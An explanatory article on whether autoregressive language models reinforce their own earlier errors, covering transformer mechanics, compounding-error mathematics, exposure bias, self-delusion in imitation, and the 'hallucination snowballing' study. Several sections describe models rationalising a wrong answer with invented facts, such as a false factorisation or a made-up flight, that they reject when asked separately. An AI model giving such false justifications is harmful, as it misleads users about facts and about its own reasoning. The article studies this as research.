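# Do autoregressive language models reinforce their own earlier errors?

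## How a model reads its own output, and three things an error might do

An autoregressive language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network takes as input the prompt and every token it has produced so far, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Its output, including any mistakes, therefore becomes part of its input. The GPT, Claude and Llama families all work this way.

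An early mistake can affect the rest of the text in at least three ways. It may go uncorrected, so that later statements that depend on it are also wrong. It may make new mistakes more likely. Or the model may go on to produce arguments for it. A wrong final answer can look much the same in all three cases, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how a model uses its earlier output.

### Choosing a token

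Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, y_T for the tokens of the output. The probability of the whole output is a product with one factor per token:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

This is the chain rule of probability. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) begin their account with it in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Any distribution over sequences can be factored this way, so the formula alone implies nothing about whether errors grow. It does show that every factor depends on all the earlier tokens, right or wrong.

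To obtain each factor, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use a toy vocabulary of four candidates for the word after "So long and thanks for". Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely word, "all", while random sampling picks it 44% of the time. Dividing the scores by a "temperature" below 1 raises the probability of the most likely word, to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5.

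Some mistakes happen by chance during sampling. A model that gives the right digit a probability of 0.9 will still write a wrong one in a tenth of samples. Greedy decoding prevents these mistakes, but not those where a wrong token has the highest probability.

Ordinary decoding never changes a token once the model has drawn it. (Beam search, which keeps several partial outputs and compares them, can still drop one.) Later text can retract the token, and *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) reports a limited number of cases in which GPT-4 acknowledged and revised an initial mistake. But a retraction only adds words, so the mistake remains in the context along with its correction.

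Pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, gives it little practice at continuing from its own output. At each position, the training procedure supplies the true next word instead of the model's own guess, a method called teacher forcing. The resulting mismatch between training on correct text and generating from possibly wrong text is called exposure bias and is the subject of the next section.

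### One step inside a transformer

Most current models are decoder-only transformers, which are built from a stack of layers. Each token position has a vector called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel between layers, in which information persists unless a later layer deletes it. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions, and a small feedforward network, which works on each position separately.

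An attention head multiplies the stream at position j by learned matrices to get a key k_j and a value v_j. At the current position t it also computes a query q_t. The key determines how well position j matches the query, and the value is the content that position j contributes. With d for the length of the key vectors, the score of position j and its weight are

s_j = q_t · k_j / √d

a_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_t))

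The head's output is the weighted sum a₁v₁ + … + a_t v_t. Another matrix maps this sum to the size of the stream, and the layer adds the result to the stream at position t. The sums stop at t because a causal mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which gives those positions a weight of zero.

For example, three positions might have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the values are the single numbers 4, 1 and 0, the output is about 2.9. If the token at the first position is wrong and has the same key but a value of −4, the output falls to −2.4. If it instead has the same value but a key that scores 0, the weights become 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21, and the output is 1.4. The other two positions gain weight here even though their own scores and values haven't changed. So a wrong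 token can change both what a head copies and how much it copies from the correct tokens around it.

During generation, the model stores the keys and values of all earlier positions in a key-value cache, which *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) treats as the model's memory state. Each step appends one new entry per layer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that reusing old entries is safe because past tokens' keys and values never change. A correction written fifty tokens after a mistake therefore does not change the mistake's entries. It can help only if later positions draw on the correction, either alongside the mistake or instead of it.

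The cache depends only on the sequence of tokens. If an experimenter types a sentence into the model's turn, the model computes the same keys and values for it as if it had sampled the sentence itself, apart from small rounding differences. The planted sentence may, however, be one that the model would hardly ever write.

### Direct and indirect influence

A mistake can reach a later token directly, when a head at the later position attends to the position of the mistake, or indirectly, through a position in between. Suppose a head at position B attends to the mistake in layer 1 and adds some of the mistake's content to B's residual stream. In layer 2, a head at position C can attend to B and pick up that content without attending to the mistake. Ferrando and colleagues call this composition of two heads a "virtual attention head". These paths are limited by depth. *Mechanistic Indicators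 of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a head in layer 3 can use earlier tokens' streams only as they stand at that layer, so it can't use what those positions compute in higher layers.

An error may also affect later output through something else the model writes. For example, a wrong subtotal can lead the model to write a wrong total, and the later steps of the calculation require only the total.

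For these reasons, a low attention weight on a mistake is poor evidence that the mistake has lost its influence. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) argue in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* that raw attention weights are unreliable as explanations because information from different tokens mixes more and more from layer to layer. *Sightline* (2026), on data flow in applications built around language models, notes that sliding-window layers give no weight to anything outside their window, and that hybrid models include state-space layers, which also carry information across positions. Once a mistake is outside the window, it can no longer affect a sliding-window layer's output directly, but it may still do so indirectly.

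### Inherited error, reinforcement and rationalisation

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary of words and integers and asked them to keep a running sum as new words came in. A small, invented example of a similar task shows the difference between carrying an earlier mistake forward and making a new one.

| Step | Number to add | Correct total | One slip | Two slips |
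|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| 2 | 25 | 42 | 43 | 43 |
| 3 | 8 | 50 | 51 | 52 |
| 4 | −6 | 44 | 45 | 46 |

In the column headed "One slip", the totals 51 and 45 are wrong, although the addition that produced them is right. They are *inherited errors*, meaning outputs that are wrong only because they correctly build on an earlier wrong value. Sinha and colleagues avoid counting them by measuring step accuracy, which scores each update of the sum regardless of whether the previous sum was correct. The column has one mistake by this measure, but comparing its totals with the correct ones would find three.

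The 52 in the last column is a new mistake, since 43 and 8 make 51. It does not establish *error reinforcement*, in which an earlier mistake in the model's own output makes a new mistake, beyond inherited error, more likely. The model might well have made a mistake at step 3 even after writing 42. Reinforcement means that it makes new mistakes there more often after writing 43 than after writing 42, which a single transcript cannot show.

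Now suppose a user asks where the 43 came from, and the model replies that the second number was 26. This would be *rationalisation*, which means giving false or selective reasons for an earlier answer because that answer is already in the text.

In the factual example, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether any US senator from New Hampshire had graduated from the University of Pennsylvania. The model answered yes and named John P. Hale, but in a separate session it gave Hale's alma mater as Bowdoin. This looks like rationalisation, because the false claim about Hale's education supports the "yes", and the separate answer suggests that the model would not have made the claim if it had not already answered yes. If the model had gone on to conclude that New Hampshire once sent a University of Pennsylvania graduate to the Senate, that would have been an inherited error, since the conclusion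 follows from the wrong answer. A wrong date for Hale's term of office would neither follow from the "yes" nor support it, but it would count towards reinforcement if such errors were more frequent after a false "yes" than after a correct "no".

Rationalisation and reinforcement can overlap. If a model invents a fact to defend a wrong answer, the invented fact is a new mistake, and it counts as reinforcement in the strict sense if the earlier answer caused it. But a model can also rationalise a wrong answer with carefully selected true facts, which adds no new false statements.

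### Why a model's own output can mislead it

There is a theoretical reason to expect more than inheritance. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their outcomes, but the records do not show what the expert knew. The model learns, correctly, that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

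When the model instead chooses by sampling from its own predictions, it picks a box at random, conditions on that choice as though the expert had made it, and predicts the prize with probability 1. The correct probability is one half. The expert's hidden knowledge is a confounder, a common cause of the choice and the outcome, but the model's own choice has no connection to that knowledge. Ortega and colleagues resolve the problem by treating the model's actions as interventions, written do(a) in causal inference. An intervention does not change beliefs about where the prize is.

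Text offers a close parallel. People who answer "yes" to a question about a senator usually have a senator in mind, so a model trained on their writing should give a high probability to a name coming next. It should do the same after a "yes" it merely sampled, and so produce a name even though no particular senator was the basis for the "yes". This argument applies to predictors trained on other people's behaviour, but Ortega and colleagues also show that suitable error signals in training can teach a system to treat data as an intervention. How far any given model makes this mistake therefore has to be tested.

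### The problem of difficulty

Question difficulty confounds the obvious measure of reinforcement, which compares the chance of an error after an earlier error, P(error | earlier error), with P(error | no earlier error). The first can be higher merely because hard questions make both earlier and later errors more likely.

Suppose that half of all questions are easy, with a 10% chance of error in each statement, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. Suppose also that, within a question, an error has no effect on later statements. Across all questions, a statement that follows an error is still wrong 43% of the time, compared with 24% for a statement that follows a correct one. The ratio is about 1.8 without any reinforcement, because a question that has already produced an error is probably a hard one.

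Studies of real text have to account for this. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, computed the same kind of ratio for unsupported claims in long factual answers by Qwen3 models of different sizes. The ratio rose with model size, from 1.08 to 1.71. It was above 1 both across all answers and when Chakrabarti controlled for topic difficulty by using only answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims. This control is only partial. Mixed answers still differ in difficulty, which inflates the ratio, and excluding answers in which every claim was unsupported removes the longest runs of errors, which lowers it.

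The quantity of interest compares the same context with the error set or removed:

effect = P(new error | context, error set) − P(new error | context, error removed)

Here the experimenter decides whether the error is present, so the difficulty of the question can no longer determine it. The experimenter must also decide how to handle the text between the error and the later step. If the model rewrites that text in each version, the comparison measures the total effect of the error, including any effect through later statements. If the experimenter holds the text fixed, the comparison measures only the remaining effect, and the record may contradict itself. For example, a running sum that goes from 43 to 50 when the number to add is 8 contains a second error. The outcome must also be a *new* error, because otherwise inherited errors will be counted as reinforcement.

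Experiments with planted errors come closest to this contrast. Sinha and colleagues fill the record of earlier turns with a chosen share of wrong answers and compare it with an error-free record. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) alter one step in a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and have the model continue from there. They sort the results by whether the model ignores the altered step, corrects it or follows it to a wrong answer. Following it may be pure inheritance, so their rate of "error propagation" does not measure reinforcement. That rate also rises as tasks get harder for the model, so difficulty can change the size of an effect as well as create the appearance of one.

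Other methods cover what experiments with planted errors leave out. Freely generated text contains mistakes that models really make, but studying it introduces the confounding just described. Researchers can test whether authorship matters by attributing the same error to the model or to someone else. Attention measurements can suggest a path through which the error influences later text, and activation patching and steering, which alter a model's internal states directly, can test whether that path affects the output. Mathematical analysis shows what would follow if errors were independent, or if each one raised the risk of the next.

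## What mathematical analysis says about compounding errors

### The chance of an error-free output

Since 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that accumulating errors doom long outputs from autoregressive models. In the version that LeCun (2024) gave in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, e is the probability that any one token takes the output outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

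P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With e = 0.01, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about 0.004% of the time. LeCun concluded that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". By September 2025 the slide included the condition "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. He had already called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*.

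The probability of an error-free output can decay exponentially with length even if errors are not independent. Let h_t be the probability of a mistake at step t when all the earlier steps are correct. By the chain rule, the probability of no mistakes in n steps is exactly (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_n). If every h_t is at least 0.01, this product is at most 0.99^n, whatever the model does after a mistake. The calculation therefore does not show whether a model reinforces its errors, because a model that corrects each mistake at once and a model that follows each mistake with ten more can have the same chance of an error-free output.

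Independence does matter if e is an average error rate. Suppose that careful writers, who get 1% of their statements wrong, produce 90% of texts, and careless writers, who get 20% wrong, produce the other 10%. The average error rate is 2.9%. If errors were independent at that rate, 5% of texts with 100 statements would have no errors. The true figure is 33%, because most of the errors are in the careless writers' texts.

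### Recovery and reinforcement

Under LeCun's formula, an answer that contains one mistake can never become correct again. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* objected that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong estimate, revise it and end with the right answer. The probability of being wrong can therefore fall as the text gets longer. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes testing LeCun's formula against a model in which an answer is either on track or off track and has some chance of recovering at each step.

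Suppose that a correct state becomes wrong with probability 0.01 per step, and a wrong state becomes correct again with probability 0.2. If w_t is the probability of being wrong at step t, then

w_{t+1} = 0.01 × (1 − w_t) + 0.8 × w_t

In the long run, w stops changing. Setting 0.01 × (1 − w) equal to 0.2 × w gives w = 0.01/0.21, or about 4.8%.

| Step | No error so far | Wrong now, without recovery | Wrong now, with recovery |
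|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% | 4.3% |
| 100 | 37% | 63% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | almost 100% | 4.8% |

If a model can recover from errors, all 100 steps of an output are right only 37% of the time, but the last step is right 95% of the time. The 37% figure matters when every step has to be right, and the 95% figure matters when only the final answer counts.

In this example, a step is wrong 80% of the time after a wrong step and 1% of the time after a correct one, so a run of errors lasts five steps on average. Such a run isn't necessarily evidence of reinforcement. If the model is keeping a running total, a single mistake may make the next four totals wrong even though the model adds correctly at each of those steps.

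The same calculation gives a much worse result when recovery is rare. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proves that if errors begin with probability e and recovery has a probability of at most c, the long-run share of wrong states is at least e/(c + e). Recovery here happens by luck, when a step applied to a wrong value produces the right one. If mistakes are spread evenly over 100 possible values, c is about e/100, and at least 99% of states are wrong in the long run. Lucky recovery is rare when a model keeps a running total, but the model can also correct the total by rechecking its work, which the argument for a tiny c leaves out.

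A model also has to correct its errors before it gives a final answer. *Faith and Fate* has a second theorem about tasks that combine many separate results. For example, multiplying by an n-digit number takes n partial products, and an error in almost any of them makes the answer wrong. If those errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the chance of a correct answer falls exponentially as n grows.

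A simple recurrence in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) does represent reinforcement. Let q be the failure probability when all earlier steps are correct, and b the amount that each earlier failure adds to it. Then

q_t ≈ q + b × (q₁ + … + q_{t−1})

which works out as q_t ≈ q(1 + b)^(t−1). With q = 0.01 and b = 0.05, the failure rate reaches 11% by step 50. These two values are only illustrative, and the paper does not fit the recurrence to data. The approximation also breaks down as the predicted probability approaches 1.

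This recurrence assumes that an error never loses its influence. If each error instead has a probability r of losing its influence at each step, the failure rate levels off at q × r/(r − b), as long as r is larger than b. With r = 0.2 and the same q and b as before, it levels off at about 1.3%. If b is larger than r, errors are reinforced faster than they lose their influence, and the failure rate keeps growing.

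External checks can speed up recovery. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) shows that accumulated error falls when a perfect verifier checks and repairs the output from time to time. Majumdar also finds that accumulation depends on how the tokens of a task's output are related, with an upper bound on the accumulated error when tokens depend only on others nearby and a lower bound when dependence is dense and long-range.

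### Errors at a few decisive tokens

LeCun's formula gives every token the same error rate. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that grammar and context nearly determine most tokens, and that only about 5% to 10% depend on distant context. If k of the n tokens are key tokens of this sort, their formula is

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

where e_non, the error rate for all the other tokens, approaches zero as context builds up.

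Concentrating the errors in a few key tokens makes little difference by itself. If 10 key tokens out of 100 each have a 10% chance of error and the others have none, the output is correct 35% of the time, compared with 37% when the same expected number of errors is spread evenly. The number of key tokens, k, matters more as the text gets longer. At 1,000 tokens, the chance of a correct output is still 35% if k stays at 10, but it falls to about 3% if k grows with the square root of length, and to about 0.003% if key tokens remain a tenth of the text.

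Arbuzov and colleagues assume that k, the number of key tokens, grows more slowly than length. However, their main evidence is that about 9% of tokens in natural text are key tokens, and if that share stays constant as length increases, exponential decay returns. They acknowledge that no one has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

Their account also predicts that an odd synonym has no later effect, but a wrong key token commits the text to a wrong course. Later tokens stay consistent with that token, so the result is fluent but wrong. This would look more like inheritance or rationalisation than a series of unrelated mistakes.

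### Exposure bias and the quadratic bound

All these calculations assume the rates of error and recovery. Researchers who study training try to explain where those rates come from. Exposure bias is one reason to expect more errors after the first, since a mistake can put the model in a context unlike those it learned from.

*Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (2026) splits the error at each step into two parts: the error the model would make even if all the earlier steps were correct, and the change in its prediction caused by its own earlier errors. For small deviations, the second part is roughly the size of the earlier deviation times the model's sensitivity to its input. Over 20 steps, a deviation that shrinks by 20% at each step falls to about 1% of its original size, while one that grows by 20% at each step becomes 38 times as large.

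Samy Bengio and colleagues introduced an early remedy, scheduled sampling, in 2015. During training, it replaces a growing share of the correct earlier words with the network's own guesses. But the network must still predict the next word of the original text, and that word may make no sense after a wrong guess.

The classic bound on compounding errors comes from imitation learning, in which a machine learns to copy an expert's decisions. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the machine to predict what the expert did in each recorded situation. Next-token prediction is behaviour cloning in which the actions are tokens.

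Suppose that the learner departs from the expert with probability ε per step, as measured in situations that the expert reaches. In the worst case, the first departure ruins every remaining step. Over H steps, the expected number of ruined steps is then at most

ε × (H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = εH(H + 1)/2

With ε = 0.001, the loss is about 5 steps out of 100, or 20 out of 200, so doubling the length quadruples the loss. If each departure ruined only one step, the loss would be 0.1 steps out of 100, or 0.2 out of 200.

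Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that quadratic growth can occur, using an example with just three states, as Foster, Block and Misra (2024) explain in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* The bound is a worst case, and it counts all steps that go wrong without separating errors caused by earlier ones from new errors.

The DAgger algorithm addresses the mismatch by letting the learner act and collecting the expert's choice of action in the situations the learner reaches. The bound on the total loss is then proportional to μH, where μ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. When an expert could repair any mistake within a step or two, μ is small and the loss grows only linearly with H.

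### Log loss and the choice of distance

The quadratic bound applies to a learner judged by how often it picks the wrong action. Language models instead train on log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct next token. The log losses for all the tokens in a text add up to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the whole text. Minimising log loss therefore fits a distribution over whole texts, even though training proceeds token by token.

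Foster and colleagues show that this can prevent amplification. They measure the gap between the true distribution P and the learned distribution Q by the squared Hellinger distance,

D²(P, Q) = sum over all texts of (√P(text) − √Q(text))²

which is 0 when the two are identical and 2 when they have no texts in common. Their theorem requires the model class, meaning the set of distributions that the network can represent, to contain the true one. For a class of M models trained on n texts, with probability at least 1 − δ,

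D² ≤ 2 ln(M/δ)/n

With a million candidate models, 100,000 texts and δ = 0.01, D² is at most 0.0004, so D is at most 0.02. If each whole output is given a score between 0 and 1, such as for whether a proof is correct, the model's average score is at most 0.02 below that of the true distribution. The bound doesn't depend on the length of the texts. Longer texts offer more opportunities for error, but they also provide more tokens from which to learn the same parameters. If each position had its own parameters, length would matter.

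Length also matters when the score adds up the loss at every step. The bound on total loss then grows linearly with length if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. If the expert's choices vary at random, the number of examples needed can still grow with the square of length. Human writing is closer to the second case. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that longer tasks did not widen the gap between learner and expert after adjusting the scores for length. Their simpler experiments with text gave a similar but less clear result.

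No real network can represent the distribution of all human text exactly, so its model class is misspecified. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that amplification can then return. In some of its examples, the best model in the class has a squared Hellinger distance of at most ε², but log-loss training selects one whose squared distance is on the order of ε²H for a text of H tokens, up to a ceiling. Ignoring constants, a best possible squared distance of 0.001 could become 0.1 at 100 tokens.

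More data does not solve this problem. A different estimator can avoid the amplification in principle, but it is computationally impractical. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that any method that minimises a sum of per-token losses can amplify the error by a factor proportional to length. For a simplified class of language models, they show that no efficient algorithm can do substantially better, under a standard cryptographic assumption.

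A 2026 result appears to contradict this. Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, measure the gap by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = sum over all texts of P(text) × ln(P(text)/Q(text))

By this measure, the learned model's divergence is at most a constant multiple of the best possible divergence, plus a term for limited data. The constant does not depend on length. The data term grows linearly with length, which no method can avoid, but it shrinks as the number of training texts increases. The theorem assumes that every model in the class gives each token at least some fixed fraction of its true probability.

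Both results can hold because the two measures change differently with length. Suppose each token is a fair coin flip and a model gives heads a probability of 0.6.

| Tokens | Squared Hellinger distance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.99 | 20 |

KL divergence is a sum over tokens, so it grows in proportion to length, while the Hellinger distance levels off near 2. If the best model's divergence doubles, the learned model's can double too, so its error can grow even though the ratio between them stays constant.

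Both measures grow with length in this example even though the flips are independent and the model is equally wrong about each one, so such growth is not evidence of reinforcement. The measures would also grow for a model that made slightly unusual word choices but got nothing wrong. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter argued that any steady difference per token makes a model's long outputs exponentially improbable as human text, and another replied that what matters is whether the text makes sense.

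KL divergence also barely measures what a model does after mistakes that people rarely make, because it averages over prefixes from the true distribution. A small divergence does guarantee that the model rarely makes such mistakes. But at a divergence of 2, reached after 100 coin flips, the standard bound on the difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any event is 1, so it doesn't rule out any difference.

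All these theorems compare a model's output with the kind of text it was trained on, given similar prompts and ordinary sampling. They do not cover errors that an experimenter plants, greedy decoding, or later training that changes the model's distribution. They also do not compare the text with the facts, so the output can contain factual errors even when both distances are zero.

### Why a perfect text predictor could still rationalise

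That failure is the one that Ortega and colleagues illustrated with the prize and the frog. Suppose that A and B are equally likely to be true, and the prompt gives no clue which one is. The writers of the training text know the answer and state it correctly 99% of the time. A perfect predictor of their text will write "A" half the time. Once it has done so, Bayes' rule gives

P(A is true | "A") = (0.5 × 0.99)/(0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.99

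The factors 0.99 and 0.01 describe how informed writers choose their words, so they should not count when the model has picked "A" at random. Treating "A" as an intervention removes them:

P(A is true | do("A")) = 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5

The difference affects what the model writes next. Suppose that writers who make a slip correct it in the next sentence 60% of the time. After its own "A", the model gives a correction a probability of 0.01 × 0.6, or 0.6%. If it treated "A" as an intervention, the figure would be 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. The model therefore almost always continues as a writer who knew that A was true would, and may well give reasons for A. When B is true, those reasons are rationalisations, even if the model has no motive to defend its earlier answer. The model's texts have exactly the same distribution as the writers' texts, even though its answers, unlike theirs, do not depend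 on the facts.

If a question has a fixed answer that informed writers always give, a perfect predictor would give it too, but a real model that lacks the answer has to guess. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that guesses that a paper's author is "Maxwell", takes its own guess as evidence and then favors that answer more strongly. The effect should be weaker when the context contains good evidence about the answer, since the guess then adds little.

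Feedback does not always correct the mistake. Ortega and colleagues simulated a game with five slot machines, in which the best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert being imitated picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If the imitator tries machine 3 and wins nothing, the probability that machine 3 is the best should fall from 0.20 to 0.08. But if the imitator also counts its own choice as evidence, the probability rises to 0.33, because the choice favours machine 3 by six to one and the loss counts against it by only three to one. In two of three sample runs, this imitator settled on a wrong machine. When it instead treated its choices as interventions, which are not evidence about which machine is best, it came to favour the best machine in all three runs.

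A similar inference can produce error reinforcement. Douglas and colleagues point out that a model trained on many agents learns to infer from an agent's actions which agent is acting. In the earlier example of careful and careless writers, the first statement has a 2.9% chance of being wrong. After one error, the probability that the writer is careless rises from 10% to 69%, and the chance that the next statement is wrong rises to 14%. In human text this is only a correlation, since carelessness causes both errors. But when a predictor samples an error itself and makes the same inference, the first error causes the risk of a second to rise. The average error rate still remains 2.9% at every position, because correct statements lower the risk of later errors.

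Better prediction of the same text cannot remove these effects, which occur even when prediction is perfect. Removing them requires training that includes the model's own choices. In a method that Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching, the model makes a choice and continues from it, while an expert who knows the hidden fact reveals what the right choice would have been. The loss depends on the probability the model gave the expert's choice. The model's own choices carry no information about the hidden fact, so it learns not to use them as evidence. Recorded text alone cannot provide this training, because it doesn't include what should follow once the model departs from what the writer wrote.

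Douglas and colleagues show that an expert is not always necessary. They imagine a trader who uses private information to make a profit every time. A model that imitates the trader without this information buys or sells at random, but predicts a profit either way. Half of the model's own trades lose money, so retraining on their results teaches it to predict a profit only half the time. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining eliminates such delusions in a simplified setting, and they observed fewer of them in small transformers playing simple games. They suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs, may help in the same way.

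Retraining works in the trading example because the market, not the model, determines the result of each trade. If a model writes both a guess and the evidence for it, and developers add that text to its training data unchecked, the text contains no outside result to correct a wrong guess. Ortega and colleagues warn that training on such text would only confirm the model's delusions.

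## Explanations written after a wrong answer

If a model treats its own guess as evidence, as in the self-delusion argument, it should go on to write reasons for the guess. In 2023 Zhang and colleagues looked for such reasons in ordinary question answering and described what they found as *hallucination snowballing*, in which a model commits to an early mistake and then makes further false claims that it would not otherwise make.

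### Three sets of questions

Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions in which a model can support a wrong answer only with a specific, checkable falsehood. One set asks whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime. All the numbers are prime, so a model that answers "no" has to give a false factorisation to support its answer. Another set asks whether a US state ever had a senator who attended a certain college. The correct answer is always no, so a model that answers "yes" has to name a senator who doesn't fit the description. The last set lists 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asks whether any series of flights leads from one city to another. None does, so a model that answers "yes" has to cite a flight that isn't on the list.

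The models usually answered the yes-or-no questions before explaining, as people do. The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.7% of GPT-4's responses and 98.4% of ChatGPT's. But these questions take several steps to work out, and a transformer has only a fixed number of layers to compute its first token. A theorem by Merrill and Sabharwal implies, under standard conjectures, that no transformer can solve large enough versions of the flight problem while computing a single token. This suggests why the first token might be little better than a guess, though it doesn't prove that a model must fail with 14 cities.

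The tests ran in April and May 2023 with greedy decoding. Whenever a model answered wrongly, it also gave a justification. The researchers extracted the false claim and asked the same model about it in a new session (the re-query).

For example, GPT-4 answered that 9791 is not prime because it equals 13 × 751, but that product is 9763. In the re-query, GPT-4 answered "No" both when asked whether 9791 is divisible by 13 and when asked whether it is divisible by 751.

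In one of the flight problems, GPT-4 gave a route from city F to city I through H, K, G and B. The problem's list included flights from F to H, H to K, G to B and B to I. The only invented flight was from K to G, which joined the two halves of the route. When asked about that flight separately, GPT-4 replied that it did not exist.

| Question set | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: false claims rejected | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: false claims rejected |
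|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 82.0% | 96.6% | 88.4% | 94.3% |
| Primes | 67.8% | 36.9% | 74.8% | 92.5% |
| Senators | 30.6% | 64.1% | 87.0% | 74.3% |

On average, ChatGPT answered 60% of the questions wrongly and GPT-4 83%. When re-queried, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. (The paper lists ChatGPT's 98 out of 153 on senators as 68.6%, but the correct figure is 64.1%, which lowers ChatGPT's average to 66%.) Zhang and colleagues' fuller 2024 version of the paper adds Llama-2-70B-chat, which answered 67% of the questions wrongly and rejected 94% of its false claims.

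The researchers did not count a false claim as snowballed if the model repeated it in a separate session. For example, GPT-4 said in both sessions that Willis Smith, a senator from North Carolina, had attended Dartmouth College. Smith never attended Dartmouth, but the repeated error may simply be a false belief.

### Reasoning first and other decoding methods

If the problem comes from answering too soon, reasoning first should help. Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to each question. They also tested this prompt on composite questions, which combine three problems of the same kind, such as three numbers to check.

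| Model | Wrong answers, original prompt | Wrong answers, step by step | Wrong answers, step by step on composite questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 60.1% | 9.4% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.4% | 3.9% | 56.9% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 66.7% | 66.9% | not tested |

The prompt nearly eliminated GPT-4's errors on the original questions. GPT-4 still rejected the false claims behind about 95% of its remaining errors, but the number of such cases fell from 1,086 to 55 in 1,500 questions. On the composite questions, ChatGPT and GPT-4 often went back to giving an answer before working it out.

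Mistakes also occurred within the reasoning. In one flight problem, ChatGPT wrote that there were three flights out of city E, when there were two, and then listed three, inventing a flight to city C. In the next step it planned a route using that flight. The invented flight may be a new error caused by the wrong count. The route is an inherited error, because it follows correctly from the invented flight.

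Reasoning before answering delays the answer, but it also gives the model many more steps in which to compute it. Either change could reduce errors, so the improvement doesn't prove that the early answer had been causing the false explanations.

Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 0.9 made little difference. GPT-4's error rate went from 83.4% to 81.7%, and the share of false claims it rejected went from 87% to 85%. Random sampling therefore does not explain most of the wrong answers.

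Beam search is more likely to help in theory, because it can drop a wrong "Yes" if everything that follows is improbable. With ten beams, Llama-2's error rate fell from 50% to 35% on primes but rose from 53% to 73% on senators, and the average error rate did not change. A wrong answer followed by a fluent false explanation can evidently be probable enough for beam search to keep it.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that training text is part of the cause. Finished documents rarely show the mistakes their writers corrected, so models are trained on few examples of backtracking. The researchers suggest training on wrong solutions followed by a retraction and a correct solution, but did not test this. Reasoning models now reason before answering without a special prompt, so the 2023 error rates are a poor guide to how these models would do on the same questions.

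### What the re-query can show

The re-query shows that a model could reject its claim when the claim stood alone, so missing knowledge doesn't fully explain the error. The re-query doesn't establish that the written "No" caused the false factorisation, because the two sessions also differed in other ways.

The second question is also easier. Checking whether 13 divides 9791 takes one division, while establishing that 9791 is prime takes many. A model can check whether a flight from K to G is on the list without searching for a route. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the term "semantic illusion" for a wrong output from a model that can correctly answer the same question or an equivalent one. Such a model can contradict itself between sessions even if it made no earlier mistake in either. Measuring the added effect of an earlier mistake would require knowing how often models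 reject their own claims after a *correct* answer. The three question sets don't allow this comparison, because a model that correctly calls a number prime gives no factorisation that it could later reject.

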